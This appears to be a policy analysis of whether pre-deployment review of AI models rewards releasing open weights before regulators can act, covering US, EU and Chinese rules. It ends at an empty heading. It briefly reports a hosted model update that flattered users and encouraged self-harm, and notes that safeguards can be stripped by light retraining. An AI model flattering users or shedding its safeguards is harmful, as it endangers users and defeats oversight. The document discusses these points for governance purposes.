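# Does Pre-Deployment Review of AI Models Reward Releasing Weights Before Regulators Can Act?

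## Pre-deployment review, open weights and regulatory arbitrage

In pre-deployment review, a government body or an independent evaluator examines an AI model before its developer releases it. Some governments now review the most powerful models, and others plan to. Review works best while the developer still holds the model, because a regulator who finds a danger can then ask for a repair or a delay. But some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, for anyone to download, and nobody can recall the copies. One concern is that the rules could encourage a developer who expects a review next year to publish the weights this year, or from another country, before the regulator can act.

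### What weights are, and why nobody can recall them

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, consists mostly of a very long list of numbers called weights. During training, a computer adjusts the weights little by little until the model does its task well. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the weights hold nearly everything that money bought. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model and alter it.

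The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, describes a scale of ways to share a model. At one end, the developer keeps the model private. Next come hosted services, where the model runs on the developer's computers and users receive only its answers. Further along, the developer lets anyone download the weights, and at the far end it also releases the training data and code, with no limits on use. Most developers of downloadable models withhold the training data and code, so "open-weight" is a more accurate term for these models than the common "open source". Users can reach a closed model only through its owner's service.

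The developer of a hosted model can watch for misuse, close accounts, repair faults and withdraw the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, then went back to the older version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download from the sharing site Hugging Face more than three million times a month.

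Copies of a model can spread before its publisher withdraws it. In April 2024 Microsoft researchers published the language model WizardLM 2, then deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a toxicity test that the company required. Several people had already downloaded it and put it back online, as 404 Media reported in *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*. Advance notice of a removal can lead to more copying. When Civitai, a site for sharing image models, announced that it would ban models that imitate real people, its users organised to save them, and 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes where the files went. Takedowns still deter casual users, but a determined person can get the model as long as one copy survives.

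Releasing a model's weights also weakens its safeguards. Developers of closed models use filters to block dangerous requests and answers, but anyone who runs a model themselves can leave the filters out. Training a model to refuse is only slightly more durable. Researchers have needed fewer than 100 training examples to reverse protections designed to resist tampering, according to a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough retraining can undo any model's safeguards, so engineers can hope only to make removing them laborious. Keeping dangerous material out of the training data seems to hold up better, but it may also deprive the model of some useful knowledge, and developers have to do it long before they consider release.

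A government order issued after release also does little once a model's weights are public. On June 12, 2026, the US government sent the AI company Anthropic an export control directive that barred foreign nationals from two of its hosted models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for every customer worldwide. The company disputed the government's reasons in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), but it complied. If the weights had been public, the same directive would have shut down Anthropic's own service but left every downloaded copy running. *Guardrails Under Test*, a July 2026 article on terrorist misuse of AI, describes this difference as a control lever that governments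 have over a closed model and lose when its weights are released.

### The kinds of review, and when each can act

Review takes several forms, which differ in what they oblige a developer to do and in how much time they leave.

| Kind of review | What it asks of the developer | When it can act | What it can do once weights are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing | Access for evaluators, by agreement | Before launch, or while the model is only a hosted service | Measure the danger and warn defenders |
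| Disclosure rule | Information, such as test results or safety plans | At release and afterwards | Inform the public |
| Independent audit | Access to the model or records for an outside examiner | Before release, or on a schedule | Judge the developer's conduct |
| Approval rule | No release until a regulator consents | Before release | Punish a developer who skipped it |
| Emergency order | An end to access or supply | At any time | Stop the publisher and any host within the government's reach |

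Voluntary testing is already routine for some companies. In the weeks before Fable 5 launched, Anthropic worked with the US government, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and private testers, who spent thousands of hours in total trying to break its safeguards. Such testing can also delay a launch. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the US government asked OpenAI to delay its GPT-5.6 models, which the company later released. The testing may therefore not be entirely voluntary. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) treats the American arrangement as a licence in all but name, and in mid-October the government had still not published its terms. Developers have reason to avoid such a review mainly if declining it has negative consequences.

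Evaluators sometimes have time to test a model between its hosted launch and the release of its weights. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, launched Kimi K3 as a hosted service on July 16, 2026 and announced that the weights would follow by July 27. UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on July 23. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. Moonshot published the weights on July 27. The two institutes had tested the model before its weights were released, which did not happen with WizardLM 2, but Moonshot did not need their consent to release them.

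A review of an open-weight model also has to cover modified versions, since other people will change the model after release. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it voluntarily tested this itself by retraining versions of them to behave badly, and it reported that even these fell short of its threshold for high capability. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) argues that voluntary effort is unlikely to suffice, because developers may skip thorough checks or pick friendly assessors. It concludes that only regulation can enforce checks before weights go public, though regulation would bring compliance costs and the risk that large firms bend the rules to suit themselves. In the United States, an approval rule would also face a constitutional difficulty, because courts might treat weights as speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating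 AI Model Weights*, advises lawmakers to build free-speech protections into any licensing scheme, however courts rule on that question.

### Why developers publish weights

The problem is difficult because developers have good reasons to publish weights besides avoiding regulators. Researchers who study what happens inside a model need its weights, because a hosted service shows them only answers. UK AISI uses open models for some of its own safety research. Organisations with sensitive data can run an open model on their own premises, where no supplier can alter or retire it. Smaller teams can adapt one to a language or profession that large companies neglect.

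Security work provides a less obvious reason. After an intrusion in July 2026, engineers at Hugging Face wanted to use AI to read the attacker's commands. Commercial services blocked their requests because the safety filters could not tell an investigator from an attacker. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the team instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days and sent no stolen credentials outside the company.

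The industry's fullest statement of the case for open weights is *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter of July 24, 2026, which Microsoft hosts and more than 270 companies and organisations have signed. The signatories argue that open weights let firms build on advanced models without paying top prices for every task, preserve competition among makers of models, chips and applications, and let customers avoid depending on one supplier. They also argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They warn that premature restrictions could "drive innovation overseas".

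Commercial interests influence this argument, but that does not make it wrong. Axios observed in *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) that a company's source of income helps predict its position, since Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to models that only they hold, while a chip maker such as Nvidia gains from every additional model. Income is only a loose predictor, as OpenAI signed the letter along with Nvidia, Google and Meta.

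The same supporters acknowledge drawbacks to open release. The letter's signatories accept that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) go further in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, and their concessions are more persuasive because several of them work at Z.AI, which develops the GLM models. They grant that a publisher cannot see abuse, fix copies that people have already downloaded, or keep labels on AI-generated images or text. They recommend more cautious warning thresholds for open releases than for closed ones. However, they note that the largest models need so much computing power that mainly well-resourced groups could misuse them.

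The danger a release adds also depends on what is already available. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, UK AISI estimated in July 2026 that the best open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months in hacking skill, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. A careful review of a closed model can therefore lose its value within about half a year if a comparable open model is released without one.

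### Regulatory arbitrage and its four routes

Regulatory arbitrage means arranging an activity so that a lighter rule applies while the substance of the activity stays much the same. A developer who releases the same model through a less regulated route is practising arbitrage, but one who qualifies for lighter treatment by removing a dangerous ability from the model is not, because that change serves the rule's purpose. Arbitrage is usually lawful. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), which looks for opportunities for arbitrage in the European Union's AI Act, borrows the word "avoision" for conduct in the grey area between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion.

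With AI models there are four main routes, and a developer can combine them.

The simplest form of regulatory arbitrage is to release weights before a rule takes effect. Lawmakers often exempt products already on the market or give them extra time to comply, a practice known as grandfathering. Unless a hosted service is exempt, launching it early only delays compliance, because the rule will apply to it for as long as it runs. Developers can't recall weights they have already released, even if the new rule formally covers older models.

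A developer can also publish from abroad. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) warns that AI companies may relocate to places with lower standards, or move only their computing work there. Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, however, as Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, and a Beijing company that publishes in Beijing has not moved to avoid regulation. The result may look identical to an American regulator, since the files reach American users either way, but a rule against relocation would not affect that company. Drawing a broader lesson from foreign supply, *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) likens weights to encryption software and contends that closing access to them, on its own, moves the danger to places that governments can see and govern less well.

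A company can publish a model through an affiliate, which is its parent, its subsidiary, or a sister company under the same owner. If a rule binds only developers above a certain revenue, a small subsidiary might publish a model that its large parent paid for. Whether this avoids the rule depends on whether the rule counts the group as one developer. The subsidiary may also be in another country.

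Finally, a developer can choose a form of release that is exempt from review. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, and Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, both reported in August 2026 that the new American review would leave out open-weight models. In Hess's account, the exemption covers those of US companies. Where review depends on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, a developer may also keep a model just below the threshold. *Red Teaming AI Policy* cites work that describes such thresholds as easy to game.

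### Three questions for the evidence

The worry about early publication runs together three claims, and someone can accept one of them and reject the others:

1. Does the rule create a reward? That is, would a developer face a lighter burden by publishing early, elsewhere, through an affiliate or in an exempt form?
2. Is the reward large enough to change a decision?
3. Has anyone acted on it?

Reading a rule's text is mostly enough to tell whether it rewards releasing weights before regulators can act. Any gaps will be in its start dates, definition of "developer" and exemptions, even if nobody has used them.

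The size of the incentive is harder to estimate. A company that earns its income by selling access to its best model gives up that income if it releases the weights, and avoiding a few weeks of testing would rarely justify the loss. But a company that already planned to release them loses almost nothing by doing so a month sooner. The incentive also depends on the likely length of the review and the chance of refusal, both of which can be weighed numerically against the lost revenue. The June order adds to the incentive to release, since customers who run their own copy of a model need not fear that a government letter will switch it off overnight.

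Showing that a developer has acted to escape review requires evidence of its motive as well as its conduct. A wish to escape review could explain an early open release, but each of the legitimate reasons would explain it equally well, and developers seldom say they are avoiding review. Better evidence would be a cluster of releases just before a review requirement takes effect and a drop just after, or a move to a new country or subsidiary that nothing else in the business explains. Researchers have counted such clusters in other industries, which have a longer history of facing new rules. Powerful open-weight models have a much shorter record, and a single well-timed release proves little.

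## What United States rules ask of open and closed models

No American law or order written for frontier models, the most capable current AI models, requires developers to get official approval before a release. The federal government runs a voluntary review and could also use its older powers over exports. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on disclosure and audits, and Congress is considering a broader bill. Where these rules treat open and closed models differently, they usually favour publishing weights, though the advantage is often small.

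### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Section 3 gave a group of agencies 60 days to build a classified benchmark of how well a model can carry out advanced cyber operations, and to set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether a model in development qualifies, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" who will get it early to strengthen critical infrastructure.

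The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so a developer who takes part may wait more than a month to launch publicly. Declining breaks no rule. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for activities including the development, publication and distribution of new models.

Taken alone, the order gives a developer almost no reason to rush to release weights. It does not distinguish between open and closed models. A model's measured ability triggers review, so a developer cannot avoid it by training with slightly less computing power, and cannot aim just below the threshold score because that score is secret. But the secrecy makes it harder for a developer to predict how officials will judge a model that skipped review. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier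 AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA director both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a July briefing for members of Congress, listed three ways a voluntary scheme could miss dangerous models: major developers might decline to join, the government might define covered models narrowly, or the review might be too short to reveal the danger. The government adopted a narrow definition of covered models within a month.

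### The unpublished August framework

On August 4, 2026, officials presented the finished framework at the White House to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. The administration has kept the text secret (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026), so outsiders know about it only from people who attended the meetings or heard about them.

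According to Axios' *Scoop*, the framework defines a covered frontier model as one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. It does not clearly define the last two terms. The framework excludes open models and explicitly states that nothing in it restricts them after release. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) cites people familiar with the talks who thought the review would probably cover OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while SpaceX and Meta might not have to take part.

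Taking part places burdens on a company that developers of exempt open models avoid. Axios reported that the company must keep the model in a high-security environment during the 30 days, log who uses it and limit its own employees' access. Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to launch as possible, when a delay is most expensive. The Congressional Research Service also expects participants to face probing questions about a model's design and training data. The limit on employee access has a safety purpose. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, observed that companies' own use of unreleased models had been a blind spot in earlier proposals, and that an unreleased OpenAI model had played a part in that summer's breach of Hugging Face.

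The exemption is also hard to apply because the review takes place before release. Until launch, the weights of every model are on its developer's own machines, so a tester cannot distinguish a model that will be sold as a service from one that will be given away. Coverage therefore has to depend on the developer's stated plans, and the published accounts do not settle what happens if those plans change. If an American company launched a hosted service and published the weights eleven days later, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3, its model might go from closed to exempt in that time. Nolan found that even companies working with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model or what would follow if they did.

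The exemption may not last. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that officials told industry at the August 4 meeting that they were considering adding open models. On August 13, *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (PYMNTS, 2026) relayed a WIRED report that the White House was preparing to include open models once they reach frontier-level capabilities. Later that month, DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, reported that the agency wanted this access but did not learn which companies were taking part. As of early December 2026, nothing public confirms that the government made the change, and outsiders cannot check because the text is still secret.

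The August press reports may also have set off a start-date rush by suggesting that open models might soon lose their exemption. An American developer with a strong open model nearly ready had a reason to publish sooner, but only a weak one, because the review it would avoid was still voluntary.

### What a closed developer risks under a voluntary scheme

Two events in the summer of 2026 show why developers may not treat the review as optional. Ramkumar reported that OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 models while the administration completed the framework. On June 12, ten days after the executive order, the government sent Anthropic the export control directive that shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

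The directive was consistent with the order's promise of no licensing, because that promise covers only what section 3 authorises. Section 5 preserves agencies' existing legal powers, including export control. A closed developer could therefore decline the voluntary review without penalty and still lose access to its market under a different law. Industry executives told Ramkumar that bypassing the review would be risky, particularly if someone raised a safety concern after launch.

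Working with government testers in the weeks before it launched Fable 5 did not spare Anthropic from the directive either. This weakens one argument for submitting to review, that it protects companies from later orders.

Two cases involving the strongest American models are a small sample, and the ban on Anthropic's models had ended by the August meeting. Still, the Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress consider how requiring Anthropic to suspend access might affect companies' willingness to comply with the executive order.

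### The case for the exemption and the case against it

The administration has not published its reasons for the exemption, so most of the defence comes from observers. Some told Nolan that it helps companies trying to catch up with the leaders by putting fewer obstacles in their way. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* says the exemption may mean the administration wants more American open models after the recent attention to Chinese ones. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, said the government "seems more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition.

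Critics respond that the exemption leaves out the models that worry Washington most, the open releases from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, told Axios that it could give Chinese open-source companies a boost.

The Chinese models are a weak ground for criticism, however. A scheme that depends on companies wanting to stay on good terms with the US government would not reach a Beijing laboratory, whether or not it covered open weights. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy made this point to Axios, calling the framework a "pre-release cooperation mechanism" and the use of Chinese models a separate fight over access and procurement. The administration has considered other tools for dealing with Chinese models, including the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American firms may not supply without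 a licence, and a rule to make American hosts of Chinese models liable for security breaches.

The critics' case is stronger for American developers. If two American companies have models with equal hacking skill, the framework as reported sends the closed model for testing, though its maker could still withdraw it, but not the open one, which nobody can recall. The 2025 AI Diffusion Rule, an export control that the government dropped before companies had to comply, similarly distinguished closed weights from published ones.

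Some open-weight developers told Nolan that the exemption could hurt them, because customers may prefer closed models that look "government-approved". A bank choosing a supplier, for example, might treat a federal test as a sign of quality. That would offset part of the exemption's benefit, and a developer selling to cautious customers could gain more by volunteering for testing than by staying out.

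The secrecy affects incentives as well as accountability. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a policy group, told Mitchell that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the programme works. A company can respond to an exemption only if it knows what the exemption covers, and those who have seen this one described in detail are mostly the large firms that were present at the discussions.

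### The FRONTIER Act's thresholds and definitions

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act with five original cosponsors from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill, H.R. 9925, is dated July 23, 2026, and Congress had not passed it by early December. The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) contains no exemption for open weights, and several of its definitions expressly include them.

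The bill covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes both the original training run and later retraining, so a developer cannot avoid the threshold by splitting the work into stages. The wording is less clear about a company that downloads another developer's model and retrains it lightly. If the original developer's computation counts towards the total, a small firm that adapts a large open model could take on the duties that apply to frontier models.

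A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the threshold by regulation but could not lower it. This is a weakness because developers keep getting more ability from the same amount of computation. In a few years, a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations may match today's largest models, and only Congress could then bring it under the Act.

The heavier duties depend on the developer's size over the previous 36 months, which the bill measures together with its affiliates.

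| Tier | Size, counted with affiliates | Main duties | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | No grace period for the transparency report; Commerce has 180 days to open a channel for incident reports |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework, hire an outside auditor every year, register with Commerce | One year after enactment or 90 days after first qualifying, whichever is later |
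| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Keep a government-licensed verifier, who reports at least every six months | One year after Commerce licenses the first available verifier or 90 days after first qualifying, whichever is later |

A developer moves up a tier only if it meets both the revenue test and the spending test. This favours companies that give models away. A start-up that spent $2 billion of investors' money on training and earned $40 million in three years would stay in the lowest tier, where it would not have to publish a safety framework or admit an auditor. A parent company's revenue also counts, so the same start-up would move up if it had a rich parent.

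However, the definition of "affiliate" has a gap. American statutes usually cover a company that controls another "directly or indirectly", but this bill covers only control "through an intermediary". Read literally, it counts a holding company two levels above a laboratory as an affiliate, but not a parent that directly owns the laboratory. A large firm could then avoid the higher tiers by training and publishing a model through a directly owned subsidiary with little revenue. This looks like a drafting error, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office describes the tiers simply as "measured with affiliates". A court might interpret the definition to close the gap, but the gap is the bill's most direct opening for release through an affiliate.

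The bill defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, which clearly includes publishing its weights. Giving access mainly for developing or evaluating the model does not count, so a developer can show a model to testers without triggering any duty. A developer might also be tempted to label a wide release a "research preview", but the exception would be hard to defend once anyone could download the files.

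The bill also treats the release of a model's weights as an example of a "substantial modification". A developer that publishes a model it has been running as a hosted service must therefore issue a new transparency report with the results of its risk assessments, but only if the release "necessitates" a fresh assessment of catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Commerce would have 180 days to write criteria for deciding when a fresh assessment is needed. The bill goes further than the August framework as reported, under which publishing the weights might take a model out of review.

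The report is due before or at release. A developer could post the report and the weights together, and the government would learn of both when everyone else did. Reports from the smallest tier of developers may also contain little detail, because the report has to list assessments made under the developer's safety framework, and only large developers must have one.

Some smaller provisions also treat open and closed models differently. If a thief copies a developer's weights, the developer must tell Commerce within 72 hours, but a developer who publishes the same weights must provide only the transparency report. A large developer's framework must describe how it protects "nonpublic" weights, a requirement that stops applying to a model once its weights are published. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that the public can find elsewhere, but only from a source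 "other than a foundation model". A developer therefore could not easily use that exclusion to argue that its model's advice on weapons is harmless because an earlier open model gives the same advice.

### What publishing during the grace period would save

The bill's start dates apply mainly to developers, not to models. Once the grace period ends, a large developer's safety framework must cover all of its frontier models, including older ones. A developer that publishes a model during the first year therefore gets no permanent exemption from the framework. It can, however, publish that model without a framework, audit or registration in place, and it cannot reverse that decision when those duties begin.

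By contrast, the bill gives the transparency report no grace period, but requires it only for models that a developer deploys or substantially modifies after enactment. A developer that published weights the day before enactment would avoid the cost of writing a report and any embarrassment from its contents.

The bill's treatment of state law widens the window. Section 9 would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting. The sponsors' summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. Section 9 has no start date and would presumably apply from enactment, while the federal framework and audit duties would begin a year later. For that year a large developer might have neither state nor federal duties in these areas, unless courts decide that "new" leaves existing state laws in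 force. This would apply to open and closed models alike, so the window would not by itself push anyone towards publishing weights. When the federal duties began, however, the developer would still control a hosted model, unlike one whose weights it had published.

The wait for outside verification would be longer. Commerce has 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the duty on very large developers starts a year after the first verifier is licensed and available for work. If Commerce takes all 180 days and then licenses a verifier immediately, the duty would take effect after about 18 months.

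### Emergency orders and weights already public

The bill's strongest power would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a developer's work on a model, or the model's release or internal use, after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could first issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgment, without notice if the danger is too close to allow it. That order would last at most 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it for up to 90 days at a time, with a new finding for each renewal. A provisional order and one final order could therefore last 135 days together. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a willful violation could bring up to ten years in prison.

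Such an order could stop a release before it happens, if the Secretary knows about it. The Secretary could learn of a release by one of the biggest developers because a licensed verifier who finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. For smaller developers, the bill gives the government no regular notice of upcoming open releases.

The order can do much less once the weights are public. It binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows of the order and acts in concert with them. The developer would have to take down its own download page, and the order could arguably also cover a hosting site that had been notified and kept distributing the files for the developer. It would not bind someone who had already downloaded the model and has no connection with the developer.

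The bill extends an order to modified models, including retrained, compressed or merged versions, and to later models trained in substantial part on the restricted one. This covers more models but binds no additional people. The developer could not evade an order by publishing a slightly altered copy, but an unconnected hobbyist who had downloaded the model could keep altering it. The bill does not provide for a recall. The time limits also suit hosted services better. A company can switch a service off for 90 days and back on when the danger has passed, while a 90-day pause in distributing a file that thousands of people already have would only slow its spread.

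By contrast, the section offers closed developers some protection. It would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier developer's model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. It also requires a decision within 30 days if the developer asks for a hearing. A directive like the one of June 12 would have to follow these steps if it were based on such a risk, but might not if it were based on other national security grounds. If fear of sudden orders pushes companies or their customers towards open weights, the bill would weaken that push.

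### State laws and Anthropic's draft bill

None of the three state laws requires developers to get approval for a model. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires published safety frameworks, protection for whistleblowers and reports of serious incidents within 15 days (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its heavier duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation.

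Illinois went further with SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026 and also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), the law is the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

A developer that published weights in December 2026 would avoid little beyond having to account for that release under New York's rules. Illinois requires yearly audits of the developer, so an early release would not exempt the company. None of the three laws can delay a launch, so they give a developer no reason to fear losing the chance to publish by waiting until January. Publishing early would save only the expense of some paperwork, which a company of that size can easily afford.

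Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, circulated a rival federal bill in Congress, and Politico published the confidential text on October 16, 2026. According to The Next Web (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress. It would not require evaluators to hold a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws, in wording that Anthropic conceded was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite.

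Whether the government can act before a court rules matters more for open weights than for closed ones. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary can issue a provisional order that no court can block before a final order follows, except on constitutional claims. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to persuade a judge first. While the judge considers the case, a hosted model does limited extra harm, and its owner can still switch it off if the government wins. A developer determined to publish weights could do so in that time unless the court immediately forbade it.

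### The reward for early release under each rule

| Rule | Trigger | Treatment of open weights | Reward for early release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 (June 2026) | Secret score on cyber tests, as judged by the NSA director | No distinction from closed models | Almost none, since review is voluntary |
| August 2026 framework, as reported | Closed model with state-of-the-art ability and national security risk | Exempt; extension to frontier-level open models reported but not confirmed | Avoids up to 30 days of review and limits on staff access; larger if the exemption is about to end |
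| Export control directive to Anthropic (June 2026) | Government decision about named models | Cannot reach copies already downloaded | Customers keep their copies if the supplier receives an order |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Training compute above 10^26, with tiers by revenue and spending | Covered; publishing weights can require a new report | Avoids a report if before enactment; avoids framework and audit duties at the time of release if in the first year; puts copies beyond emergency orders |
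| California SB 53 | Training compute above 10^26, with heavier duties by revenue | Disclosure without approval | None left, as the law is already in force |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developer by revenue | Disclosure without approval | Small: avoids disclosure about releases before January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developer | Annual audit without approval | Small: audits start in 2028 but examine the developer |
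| Anthropic's draft bill (October 2026) | Imminent catastrophic risk proved in court | No power to recall published copies reported | Possibly large in a contested case, if weights come out before a court rules |

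## Cut-off dates and territorial reach in European and Chinese rules

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, already binds developers, whereas the American federal review is voluntary. Neither requires official approval before a release. Developers could try to lighten their burden under the Act by using its start date, which gives older models extra time, its training compute threshold, its exemption for open models, or its coverage of developers outside Europe. China's main AI rules cover services offered to the Chinese public. In October 2026, its government also began to regulate how model technology leaves the country.

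### The August 2025 date rule

The Act's duties on general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks and be built into many products, took effect on August 2, 2025. The European Commission usually counts a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate text, audio, images or video, according to CADE Project's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*. The provider, normally the developer, must write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

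Baker McKenzie's *General-purpose AI Obligations Under the EU AI Act Kick in* (2025) explains that the Act's obligations for general-purpose AI cover models placed on the market on or after August 2, 2025. *Article 111* of the Act gives providers of older models until August 2, 2027 to comply. A provider places a model on the market when it first supplies it in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays, so a model that a company offers as a free download counts.

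White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force on July 27, 2026 and gave businesses more time to meet the requirements for high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants. The amended *Article 111* still requires older general-purpose models to comply by the 2027 date, but it exempts high-risk systems that reach the market before December 2, 2027 from the high-risk requirements unless their designs later change significantly. High-risk systems meant for public authorities must still comply by August 2, 2030. The original cut-off for the exemption was August 2026, so the amendment gave companies 16 more months to release systems that qualify.

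### What a developer gained by releasing a day early

Suppose two companies released similar open models, one on August 1, 2025 and the other a day later. The second company had to meet the duties at once, while the first had until August 2027. The one-day difference matters most between August 2026 and August 2027, because the Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models until August 2, 2026. It can now impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

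The gain depends on the model. A small open model is exempt from the two documentation duties anyway, so its developer gained only two years without having to provide a copyright policy or a training-data summary. This could still help a company that expected the summary to attract lawsuits. The developer of one of the largest models gained more, because it could publish the model without first evaluating it and reducing its risks as the Act requires.

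In 2027 the duties will apply to these older models too, but the Commission's guidelines do not require a provider to retrain an old model or make it unlearn material where that is impossible, as long as the provider discloses and justifies the gap. A company can write a missing document two years late, but it cannot add a safeguard to copies that people downloaded in 2025. Delaying a requirement to test models before release therefore exempts open-weight models released in the meantime from that requirement in practice.

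The Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, so developers had a year's notice of the August 2, 2025 cut-off. The cut-off did not determine the timing of every release, since OpenAI published its gpt-oss models on August 5, three days too late for the extra time to comply.

### How a later modification affects the extra time

Simmons & Simmons' *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act* covers the easy cases. If both the original model and a modified version reached the market before August 2, 2025, neither has to comply until 2027. If both came afterwards, both must comply from the start. The harder case is a model released before that date and modified after it, where the compliance date for the new version seems to depend on who made the changes.

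The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run, the long first stage of training, as a single model. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* notes that the guidelines are not binding but that the Commission will base its enforcement on them. On that reading, a developer that released a model in July 2025 could retrain it, publish the improved version in 2026 and still have until 2027 to comply. Only a model from a new pre-training run would lose the extra time.

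This interpretation is generous, because developers now add a lot of ability after pre-training. It is also uncertain, because the Commission uses it to decide which duties a provider owes over a model's life, and a court could read the date rule more strictly.

Another company that modifies the model becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original training. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the limit is 10^25. A company that exceeds the limit after August 2025 cannot rely on the original model's date. A company that stays within it, as most companies adapting an open model would, takes on no provider duties. If the modifier cannot find out how much compute the original training used, the limit under the guidelines is a third of the relevant legal threshold.

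### Notice to the Commission before release

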